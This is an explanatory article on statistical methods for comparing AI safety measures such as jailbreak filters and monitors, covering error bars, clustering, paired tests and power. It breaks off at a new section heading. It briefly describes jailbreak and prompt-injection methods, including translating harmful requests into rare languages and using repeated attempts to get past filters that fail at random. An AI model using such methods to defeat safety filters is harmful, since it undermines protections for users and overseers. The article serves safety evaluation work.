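# Reporting full distributions and significance tests when comparing AI safety measures

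## What an average score measures and what it hides

A safety measure is anything developers add to an AI system, or change in it, to reduce harm. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a prompt. Developers can filter out dangerous prompts before they reach the model, train the model to refuse harmful requests, try to remove dangerous knowledge from it (unlearning), or monitor its outputs while it runs. Papers also call these measures interventions, defences or guardrails, though "guardrails" usually means filters and monitors that don't change the model itself.

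Researchers usually compare safety measures on three outcomes. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, such as getting instructions for building a phishing website, for which the system gives an answer that a judge counts as harmful. Attackers often disguise these requests with a trick called a "jailbreak". The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Latency is the time a user waits for an answer, which safety measures usually lengthen. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines the extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it, so averaging is part of the definition.

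None of these outcomes is enough alone, since a filter that blocks every prompt has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A milder version of this trade-off appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with permissible security work and refused malicious requests least often.

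Developers tend to report each outcome as one number. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a two-stage filter against jailbreaks, reports that its final system has a relative compute overhead of 3.5%, a discovery rate of 0.00505 for high-risk vulnerabilities, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on real user traffic. Few papers on language models address how far off such numbers might be. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the 16.0% figure describes the field at large more than safety research.

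### From prompts to a percentage

An attack success rate is calculated from a system's answers to a list of prompts, questions or tasks. The system answers each item once or several times, and the answers vary because a language model normally picks each next word by a random draw from the likely ones. The model can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a research review from the 2026 ICLR conference, reports that evaluators nonetheless often treat models as deterministic. It also lists hardware and the test environment among the sources of variation.

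A judge then scores each answer. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, and in the simplest case it gives 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The published rate is the mean of these scores. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic describes running each of 61 malicious prompts to a coding agent ten times, and reports a refusal rate of 90.3% for the underlying model across the 610 answers. The rate would be about the same whether the model refused every prompt about nine times in ten, or refused 55 of the prompts every time and the other six never.

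The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of system. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreaks on three open models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in several ways. One attack translated the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Under a keyword rule that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, this attack scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight. When a language model graded the answers using written criteria for how specific and convincing they were, the same attack scored 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers also read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

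When an attacker gets several tries at a goal, researchers commonly count the goal as met if any try succeeds. The attack success rate is then the share of goals met, not the share of answers that meet them, and it rises with more tries even if the system stays the same.

### Estimates and estimands

The published rate is an estimate of the estimand, the true quantity a reader wants to know. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the difference with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages are facts about the patients in the trial, but they are only evidence for the claim that the new treatment is superior, because that claim also covers other patients. Similarly, the share of 100 test prompts that a filter blocks is only evidence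 of how well it will block other prompts once deployed.

The quantity an average score should estimate depends on the claim being made. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed questions of a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be chosen for the test. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

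Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from an infinite pool, to estimate a system's average score over the whole pool. Miller splits the score on each item into two parts, s = x + ε, where x is the average score the system would get on that item over endless repeats and ε is how far a single attempt differs from that average by chance. For example, if a prompt gets past a filter 30% of the time and each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, x is 0.3 and ε is either +0.7 or −0.3. The test's average score therefore depends on chance both in which items the researcher picked and in how the system happened to answer them.

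### The vocabulary of chance

One made-up example can illustrate most of the relevant statistical terms. A laboratory tests a filter with one attempt on each of 100 prompts, and the filter's true attack success rate is 10%.

A distribution is the set of possible values and how often each occurs. If the laboratory repeated its test many times on fresh prompts, it would see 10 breaches most often, 7 or 13 fairly often and 20 almost never. A percentile is the value that a given percentage of observations do not exceed. If a filter adds 0.2 seconds to 90 requests out of 100 and 3 seconds to the other ten, the 50th percentile of the delay (p50, the median) is 0.2 seconds and the 95th (p95) is 3 seconds. No user experiences the mean delay of 0.48 seconds.

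The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the estimand due to sampling. For a filter with a 10% breach rate, it is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.3 points with 10,000. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so 10 breaches in 100 prompts give a range of roughly 4% to 16%. The 95% means that if the method's assumptions hold, about 95 of every 100 intervals it produces in repeated studies will contain the estimand.

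Anthropic reports margins of error for many of its results. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behind Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases and the earlier Mythos 5 in 54%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. Anthropic called the two models' overall performance in this area comparable, though the averages alone would show a six-point improvement.

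The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Suppose the first filter lets through 10 of 100 prompts and a second filter lets through 15 of another 100. If the two had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more in either direction in roughly three out of ten such comparisons, so p is about 0.3. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that the filters have the same true rate, a p-value of 0.3 does not mean there is a 30% probability that they do.

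A false positive is a difference that a study reports when none exists. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about five in every 100 comparisons between identical filters will produce one. A false negative is a true difference that the study misses, and power is the probability of detecting a true difference. If two filters' true rates are 10% and 15%, a study with 100 prompts per filter has a power of about 0.19, so about 81 in 100 such studies would find no significant difference. With 1,000 prompts per filter, the power is about 0.92. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two filters are equally good.

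Both error terms also apply to single decisions. When a judge counts a harmless answer as harmful, that is a false positive. A filter that blocks 3 of 1,000 harmless requests has a false positive rate of 0.3%, and Wang and colleagues measure over-refusal this way.

### Two filters with the same mean

Suppose two filters are tested on the same 100 harmful prompts. Filter A has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt. Filter B always fails on two of the prompts and never fails on the other 98. With one attempt per prompt, both have an expected attack success rate of 2%.

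Now let an attacker try each prompt K times, and count the prompt as breached if at least one attempt gets through. If the filter fails on a prompt with probability p, it holds on a single attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it holds K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one failure is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With filter A, the chance that all 50 attempts on a prompt fail is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the attacker breaches about 64% of the prompts. With filter B, p is 1 on two prompts and 0 on the rest, so the share of prompts breached stays at 2% however many attempts the attacker makes.

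| Attempts per prompt | Filter A: expected share breached | Filter B: expected share breached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% |

These two filters are the limiting cases. Under the same assumptions, any filter with a mean of 2% ends up between 2% and 64% after 50 attempts. At a given mean, uneven failure probabilities across prompts lower the share that an attacker eventually breaches, because the curve of 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens as p grows. For example, raising one prompt's failure probability from 2% to 4% increases its risk over 50 attempts from 64% to 87%, but lowering another's from 2% to zero, which keeps the mean unchanged, reduces its risk from 64% to zero.

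B is still worse than A in one respect, because anyone who finds one of its two holes gets through on the first try. An engineer who finds the holes can close them, though. A has no specific hole to close, but limiting repeated attempts would contain most of the damage.

One run is not enough to reliably distinguish A from B. B always has exactly two breaches, while A averages two, with none in about 13% of runs and five or more in about 5%. A second run is more informative because B will fail on the same two prompts again, while A will most likely fail on different ones. Seeing this requires the results for each prompt, since the average scores don't show which prompts failed.

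Real systems fall between these extremes. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, the models' results were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions, which is closer to filter B. On questions about the validity of logical arguments, their results varied more within each question, closer to filter A.

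Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar contrast in attacks. They put 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Llama 2, 49 times each, under a range of settings for the randomness of its answers. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness. Many prompts had become less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

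As K grows, the average depends increasingly on the prompts with the lowest success probabilities. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked the formula on records of repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average of this chance over all prompts fell much more slowly, because a small group of prompts was very resistant. Llama 3 8B had no such group, and its average fell much faster.

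Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, fit this account. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for fifteen. The formula would give about 5.8% for fifteen attempts if every scenario carried the same risk. For Fable 5.1, the rate at fifteen attempts was 1.0% overall, but 4.1% when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

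The formula requires independent attempts and a fixed p, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that it may not describe an attacker who adapts from one attempt to the next.

### Chance and the choice of the mean

More prompts and more runs help to show whether a difference between two means is more than chance, but no amount of data settles whether the mean is the right thing to compare. A laboratory could test filters like A and B once on each of a million prompts, find 2% for both, and rightly conclude that their means do not differ. An operator whose users can retry without limit would still be wrong to treat the filters as interchangeable. Average over-refusal rates have the same limitation. If all users send equally many requests, a refusal rate of 0.05% could mean that each user is refused once in 2,000 requests, or that one user in 2,000 is refused every time.

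Chouldechova and colleagues separate reliability, which concerns sampling variation, from validity, which concerns bias and systematic mismeasurement. In their medical example, comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be meaningless however many patients took part. A judge's errors can also invalidate a comparison. They describe two systems with the same true attack success rate, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. With enough prompts, the 14-point gap becomes statistically significant, although the two systems are equally easy to attack.

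## Statistical theory: the uncertainty of a difference between two systems

Statistical theory covers the uncertainty that comes from chance in the choice of items and in the systems' answers. A standard error measures this uncertainty but does not correct for a biased judge. Miller gathered the relevant formulas for language models in 2024, and several later papers extend them or test them on real data.

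### The standard error of one score

If the n items in a test are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

where Var(s) is the variance of the item scores, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. When every score is 0 or 1, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n), with p the share of items that score 1. A filter that fails on 30 of 500 prompts has a failure rate of 6% and a standard error of 1.06 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items. The short version does not hold for graded scores, such as a judge's rating of harm between 0 and 1. The technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used it for fractional scores anyway, which Miller says tends to make the error bars too wide.

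Miller's split of each score into x, the system's long-run average on the item, and ε, the luck of one attempt, carries over to the variance:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]

Var(x) measures how much the items differ from one another, and E[σ²] is the average variance of repeated answers to the same item. If a researcher runs each item K times and averages the results, E[σ²] falls to E[σ²]/K and Var(x) doesn't change. Miller gives the example of a test whose items range evenly from impossible to certain. In that example, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so two attempts per item cut the total variance by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

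The two filters with a 2% mean in the previous section are the extreme cases. With one attempt on each of 100 prompts, both have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Repeating the prompts enough times shrinks this error almost to zero for the filter that fails at random, but doesn't reduce it for the filter with fixed holes, because a different set of prompts could hit a different number of holes.

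Nobody draws safety prompts at random from a pool of all possible attacks, so the sampling assumption behind these formulas is only partly true. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use; Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks. The standard error therefore describes how the score would vary over new prompts of the same kind, and does not account for any difference between those prompts and real use. Ignoring the variation due to the choice of prompts is rarely better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts doing so only when the goal is to measure performance on that fixed set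 of questions, as in a driving test whose questions are public.

### Lowering the temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so repeated answers mostly agree and the noise seems to disappear. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise, and two small examples show why.

Suppose a model answers each item on a true/false test with a single word, and its chance of being right is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across the items. At the normal temperature of 1, the variance between items is 1/12 and the variance within items is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model gets an item right if its chance was above one half and wrong otherwise. The variance within items falls to zero, and the variance between items triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, so a single run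 is as noisy as before, but repeating the run no longer reduces the noise.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average. If the model's chance of being right varies from 1/3 to 1, it averages 2/3 at the normal temperature and 3/4 at zero. This shift could be dangerous in a safety test. In the same simplified setting, a model that complies with a harmful request on 30% of tries at the normal temperature would always refuse it at temperature zero. It would look perfectly safe on that prompt, but users at the normal temperature would still get the harmful answer 30% of the time. Because lowering the temperature changes the estimand, it makes sense only if the developer will also deploy the model at the lower setting.

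Even if a model always gives the same answers, its score is uncertain because it depends on which questions were chosen. In Wang's example, two deterministic models answer the same 100 true/false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The number right would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so the two-question lead is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

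### Related items

Many safety tests break the assumption of independent draws. A researcher may write ten variants of one template, translate a request into several languages, or run each prompt ten times, and then count every answer as a separate observation. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called this error pseudoreplication, and *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, applies the term to evaluations that pool repeated answers.

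In the coding-agent test of Claude Fable 5.1, which ran 61 malicious prompts ten times each, the model refused 90.3% of the time. If the 610 answers were independent, the standard error of that rate would be 1.2 points. If instead each prompt had the same outcome in all ten runs, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be 3.8 points. The simplest way to account for correlation between runs of the same prompt is to average each prompt's ten runs and calculate the standard error from the 61 averages.

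For groups of different but related items, Miller borrows the clustered standard error from the social sciences. It adds a correction to the ordinary formula:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same group. If two items in a group both score above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If all items in each group have the same score, each group counts as one observation.

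Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three question sets. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, with several questions per passage, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems in ten languages.

| Question set | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
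| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A threefold increase in the standard error means that the 9,622 DROP questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The correction isn't always this large, as RACE-H shows. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 in simulations with increasingly strong grouping. Underestimating the standard error may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument* accounts for paraphrased questions by resampling whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each together.

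When groups are of similar size, a rule from survey sampling gives a quick estimate. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Kaur applies it to harmful prompts written from templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are worth about 290.

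Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on whatever unit the researcher drew at random, such as the passage of text. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this method and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8 to 12%.

Sometimes it's unclear what unit a published figure uses. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

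### Differences on shared items

A comparison has to deal with the errors of two scores. If each system answers its own set of items, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which for two equally uncertain scores is about 1.4 times the error of either. When both systems answer the same items, a researcher can do better by subtracting the scores item by item and treating the differences dᵢ as the data:

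SE(paired) = √(Var(d) / n)

Some prompts are hard for any filter, and subtracting one system's score from the other's on each prompt removes the difficulty they share. In Miller's notation, this reduces the variance of the difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where the covariance is positive if the two systems tend to do badly on the same prompts. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on the questions in popular tests, and calls the gain in precision "free".

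Pairing does not always reduce the standard error when comparing safety measures. Two filters trained on similar data will probably miss similar prompts, but a filter and a monitor that work on different principles may have different weaknesses. If one tends to fail on prompts where the other succeeds, the covariance is negative and the unpaired formula gives a standard error that is too small. The paired formula is correct whether the covariance is positive or negative.

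Wang shows that pairing lets smaller gaps reach significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing helped less in Mandujano Reyes's study of six small open models on 1,497 questions. It shrank the standard errors of the differences, but five of the 15 comparisons between models were significant with or without pairing.

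Applying the clustered formula to the paired differences accounts for both pairing and clustering. Miller does this for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions (95% interval +1.2 to +3.8), but trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval (−7.2 to +1.0) and by 2.7 on MGSM (−6.1 to +0.7). Only the first interval excludes zero, so only Galleon's lead is clearly more than chance, even though counting wins would favour Dreadnought.

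### A worked example with two filters

Suppose a laboratory tests two filters on the same 500 harmful prompts, running each filter once per prompt. Filter A fails on 30 prompts (6%) and filter B fails on 20 (4%). Both filters fail on 16 of the same prompts.

| | B holds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds | 466 | 4 | 470 |
| A fails | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 480 | 20 | 500 |

A's 95% interval runs from 3.9% to 8.1% and B's from 2.3% to 5.7%, so the intervals overlap. The unpaired standard error of the two-point difference is 1.38 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.15.

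McNemar's test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, uses the pairing. The filters did equally well on 482 of the prompts, so the test considers only the other 18, of which 14 defeated only A and 4 defeated only B. If the filters were equally good, each of these 18 prompts would be equally likely to defeat only A or only B, like the toss of a fair coin. Of the 262,144 possible results of 18 tosses, 8,096 are at least as lopsided as 14 to 4 in either direction, which gives an exact p-value of 0.03.

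With more disagreements, researchers often replace the exact coin-toss calculation with an approximation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, calculates (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two disagreement counts, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For 14 and 4, this also gives a p-value of about 0.03. A common rule is to use the exact version for fewer than 20 disagreements. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version too conservative and prefer the mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.019 here. With fewer than six disagreements, the exact version cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however many prompts the test contains.

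A paired permutation test works for both pass-or-fail results and graded scores. The researcher randomly swaps or keeps the labels A and B on each prompt, recalculates the overall difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose difference is at least as large as the observed one. With one pass-or-fail result per prompt, swapping labels changes the difference only on the 18 prompts where the systems disagree, so going through every possible shuffle gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

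These tests require more than the two failure rates. With the same published rates of 6% and 4%, the exact p-value would be 0.20 if A and B had no failures in common, and 0.002 if A also failed wherever B did. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* comes with the raw scores of all 19 models on every test pair, so anyone can redo its comparisons.

Now suppose the 500 prompts are ten variants each of 50 templates, and the differences between the filters have a correlation of 0.2 within a template. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the standard error of the difference grows by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7.

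| Analysis | SE of difference (points) | 95% interval (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, prompts independent | 1.38 | −0.7 to 4.7 | 0.15 |
| Paired, prompts independent | 0.84 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.02 |
| Paired, 50 templates | 1.41 | −0.8 to 4.8 | 0.16 |

(The table uses the normal approximation throughout, which is why the second p-value is 0.02 instead of McNemar's 0.03.)

The grouping has cancelled the whole advantage of pairing. McNemar's p-value no longer applies, because the 18 disagreements are not independent. In an extreme case, the 14 failures unique to A could all come from two templates, seven from each, and the four unique to B from a third. The evidence would then be two templates on which A failed more often and one on which B did, and a permutation test that swaps the system labels on whole templates would give p = 0.5.

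The error of the comparison depends on the correlation between differences, which can be much smaller than the correlation between the scores themselves. If a template is hard for both filters, its variants will score alike, but subtraction removes that shared difficulty. A template inflates the error only if it is harder for one filter than for the other. Researchers should therefore estimate the correlation from the item-by-item differences rather than reuse someone else's figure for a single system's scores.

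### The overlapping-intervals error

The overlapping intervals in the first step of this example do not justify concluding that the filters don't differ, though many readers would have stopped there and done so. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that the 95% intervals for two estimates can overlap even when the p-value for their difference is below 0.05, although intervals that don't overlap do imply a p-value below 0.05.

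Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant at the 0.05 level, because independent errors partly cancel. If two scores have the same standard error, their intervals just touch when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. But the standard error of the difference is only 1.41 times that of each score, so a gap of 2.77 standard errors is enough for p = 0.05. These figures assume independent samples. When both systems are tested on the same items, overlap is an even poorer guide to significance, because the separate intervals don't show how often the systems fail on the same items.

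Error bars of one standard error on each side mislead in the opposite direction. They cover the true value only about 68% of the time, and two of them can fail to overlap when p is as high as 0.16. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that AI developers who plot error bars usually plot standard errors, often without a label to distinguish them from 95% intervals. Reporting a single confidence interval for the difference avoids both mistakes.

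### How many items a comparison needs

Before running a test, a researcher can calculate how many items it needs. Suppose the aim is to detect a true difference δ with 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For this to happen in 80% of studies, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives Miller's formula:

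n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

ω² is the variance between items of the true difference between the systems, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of repeated answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per item. Since δ enters as a square, detecting half the difference takes four times as many items.

Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 items, assuming that ω² is 1/9 and that the answers involve no randomness, and concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions. But ω² should be 1/12 under the stated conditions (scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models), which reduces the requirement to about 727 items. The assumption of no randomness affects the result much more. With one right-or-wrong answer per item and σ² at 1/6 for each model, as in Miller's earlier example, the requirement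 rises to about 3,600. Extra attempts per item can replace some of the extra items. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, going from one attempt per item to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Comparing two filters takes more prompts when failures are rare. For filters tested on separate prompts, the term in brackets is p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B). Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 prompts per filter, but distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. If the filters share their prompts, and A shares 80% of B's failures as in the worked example, about 1,100 prompts are enough, though the formula is only a rough guide with so few failures. A design effect of 2.8 would raise this to about 3,000.

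Popular safety benchmarks are smaller than this. Kaur calculated the power of eight of them to detect a halving of the harm rate. From a starting rate of 1%, AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had a power of about 23%, HarmBench, with 400, had 19%, and none of the eight reached 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts per system in a two-sided test. From a starting rate of 8%, half of the benchmarks reached 80%. Comparing two systems is also harder than setting an upper bound on one system's harm rate. If a system gives no harmful answer to 520 independent prompts, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence that its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, but the same benchmark would have little power to distinguish that system from a slightly worse one.

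An underpowered test misses real differences and exaggerates the ones it finds. With true failure rates of 1% and 2% and 500 prompts per filter, the standard error of the difference is 0.77 points, so only an observed gap of about 1.5 points or more is significant. Every significant result in favour of the better filter therefore overstates the true one-point gap by half or more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) credits Card and colleagues' *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) with showing low power and exaggerated effects in work on GLUE, then a leading set of language tests. Mandujano Reyes cites Dror and colleagues' *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (2018) for its warning that many uncorrected tests produce many false discoveries.

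After a study, the smallest effect it could have detected is more useful than its power. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with language models that edit program files. The experiment's size was planned by counting repeated runs as separate data points, but the analysis later used the task as the unit. This left 36 tasks, a number that wasn't based on any calculation, so the paper reports minimum detectable effects. For one model, a change in wording coincided with a gain of 27.6 points, but the smallest gain the design could reliably detect was 34.9 points, so the experiment could neither establish nor rule out a 27.6-point effect.

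### The dispute over significance testing

Statisticians disagree about whether researchers should call results significant at all. In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) argue for dropping 0.05, or any other threshold, as a condition for publishing or believing a result. Their main objection is that the hypothesis under test, an effect of exactly zero with no systematic error, is almost never plausible in the biomedical and social sciences. They add that thresholds lead researchers to take a significant result as proof of an effect and a non-significant one as proof of no effect. They would keep p-values, but as one piece of evidence alongside data quality, costs and benefits, and earlier findings.

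The first objection applies fairly well to safety measures. Two different filters will hardly ever have exactly the same failure rate, so with enough prompts almost any comparison becomes significant, and the open questions are which filter is better and by how much. The second objection concerns an easy mistake to make with a table of results. Suppose one filter beats the undefended model with p = 0.04 and another does so with p = 0.06. It doesn't follow that the first filter is better than the second, and a direct comparison might give a p-value close to 1.

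In *Moving to a World Beyond “p < 0.05”*, an editorial in a journal of the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar (2019) told researchers to stop using the words "statistically significant" entirely. They also warned against treating confidence intervals as a yes-or-no test by checking only whether zero lies inside. More than 800 researchers signed a comment in *Nature* making the same demand, according to Retraction Watch's *Time to say goodbye to “statistically significant” and embrace uncertainty, say statisticians* (2019).

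Wasserstein was executive director of the American Statistical Association (ASA), and its president worried that readers would take the editorial for official policy. She convened a task force whose members included Yoav Benjamini and Bradley Efron. Their 2021 reply, the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, calls p-values and significance tests important tools that researchers should not abandon. The task force blames much of the trouble on poor design, selective reporting and neglect of uncertainty, which would damage any other method too. It considers thresholds helpful "when actions are required", provided that researchers set them according to the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision.

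Others would keep a significance threshold but make it stricter. A group of 72 researchers proposed 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, and *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) argues that a lower threshold reduces the false positive rate whatever the prior odds. But a lower threshold also means missing more real differences or running larger tests. Telling a 1% failure rate from 2% with 80% power would take about 3,900 prompts per filter at 0.005, compared with 2,300 at 0.05.

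The dispute has changed practice very little. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of the decade from 2016, cites a count of p-values in biomedical papers. In every year since 1998, between 94% and 98% of the papers that reported p-values had at least one at or below 0.05. The review also cites a comparison from psychology that favours the task force's diagnosis. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of standard articles, compared with 44% of articles that a journal had accepted before anyone knew the results. The tests were presumably much the same, but researchers had more room to choose what to report in the standard articles.

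The two camps disagree more about labels than about reporting. Wasserstein and colleagues want every estimate to come with a measure of its uncertainty, and the task force calls capturing that uncertainty critical. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends reporting the absolute effect first, then the relative effect, an interval for the difference, and the conditions under which the claim holds, with the p-value in support. In the worked example, a laboratory would report that B's failure rate was 2.0 percentage points lower than A's (95% interval 0.3 to 3.7), a reduction of one third, with one attempt per prompt and independent prompts. Readers can see from the interval that B's true advantage might be large or negligible, which they couldn't tell from "p = 0.03" alone.

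Intervals are even more useful when a paper claims that a safety measure has no drawbacks. Suppose a model refuses 4% of 250 harmless prompts, the number in the over-refusal test XSTest, both with and without a filter. The difference is zero and not significant, but its unpaired 95% interval runs from −3.4 to +3.4 percentage points, so the filter might have nearly doubled over-refusal. Patra and Jha recommend that anyone claiming a negligible effect decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects that large.

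A 95% interval loses its stated coverage, however, if a team computes 20 intervals and reports the most impressive, or keeps adding prompts until the interval excludes zero. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, testing the data up to 100 times and stopping at the first p < 0.05 produced a false effect in 37.6% of studies.

For safety measures, the task force has the stronger argument on one point, because a developer must eventually decide whether to deploy a filter, and any rule for deciding contains a threshold. McShane and colleagues are right that there is no reason for that threshold to be 0.05. Kaur shows how to derive one from the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers a model equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or an acceptable 0.5%, and regards an unsafe deployment as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should approve the model only if the evidence shifts the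 odds towards safety by a factor of 100, which takes 915 independent prompts with no harmful answers. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator needs 9,204 such prompts.

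## Simulation studies: which error bars hold in small tests

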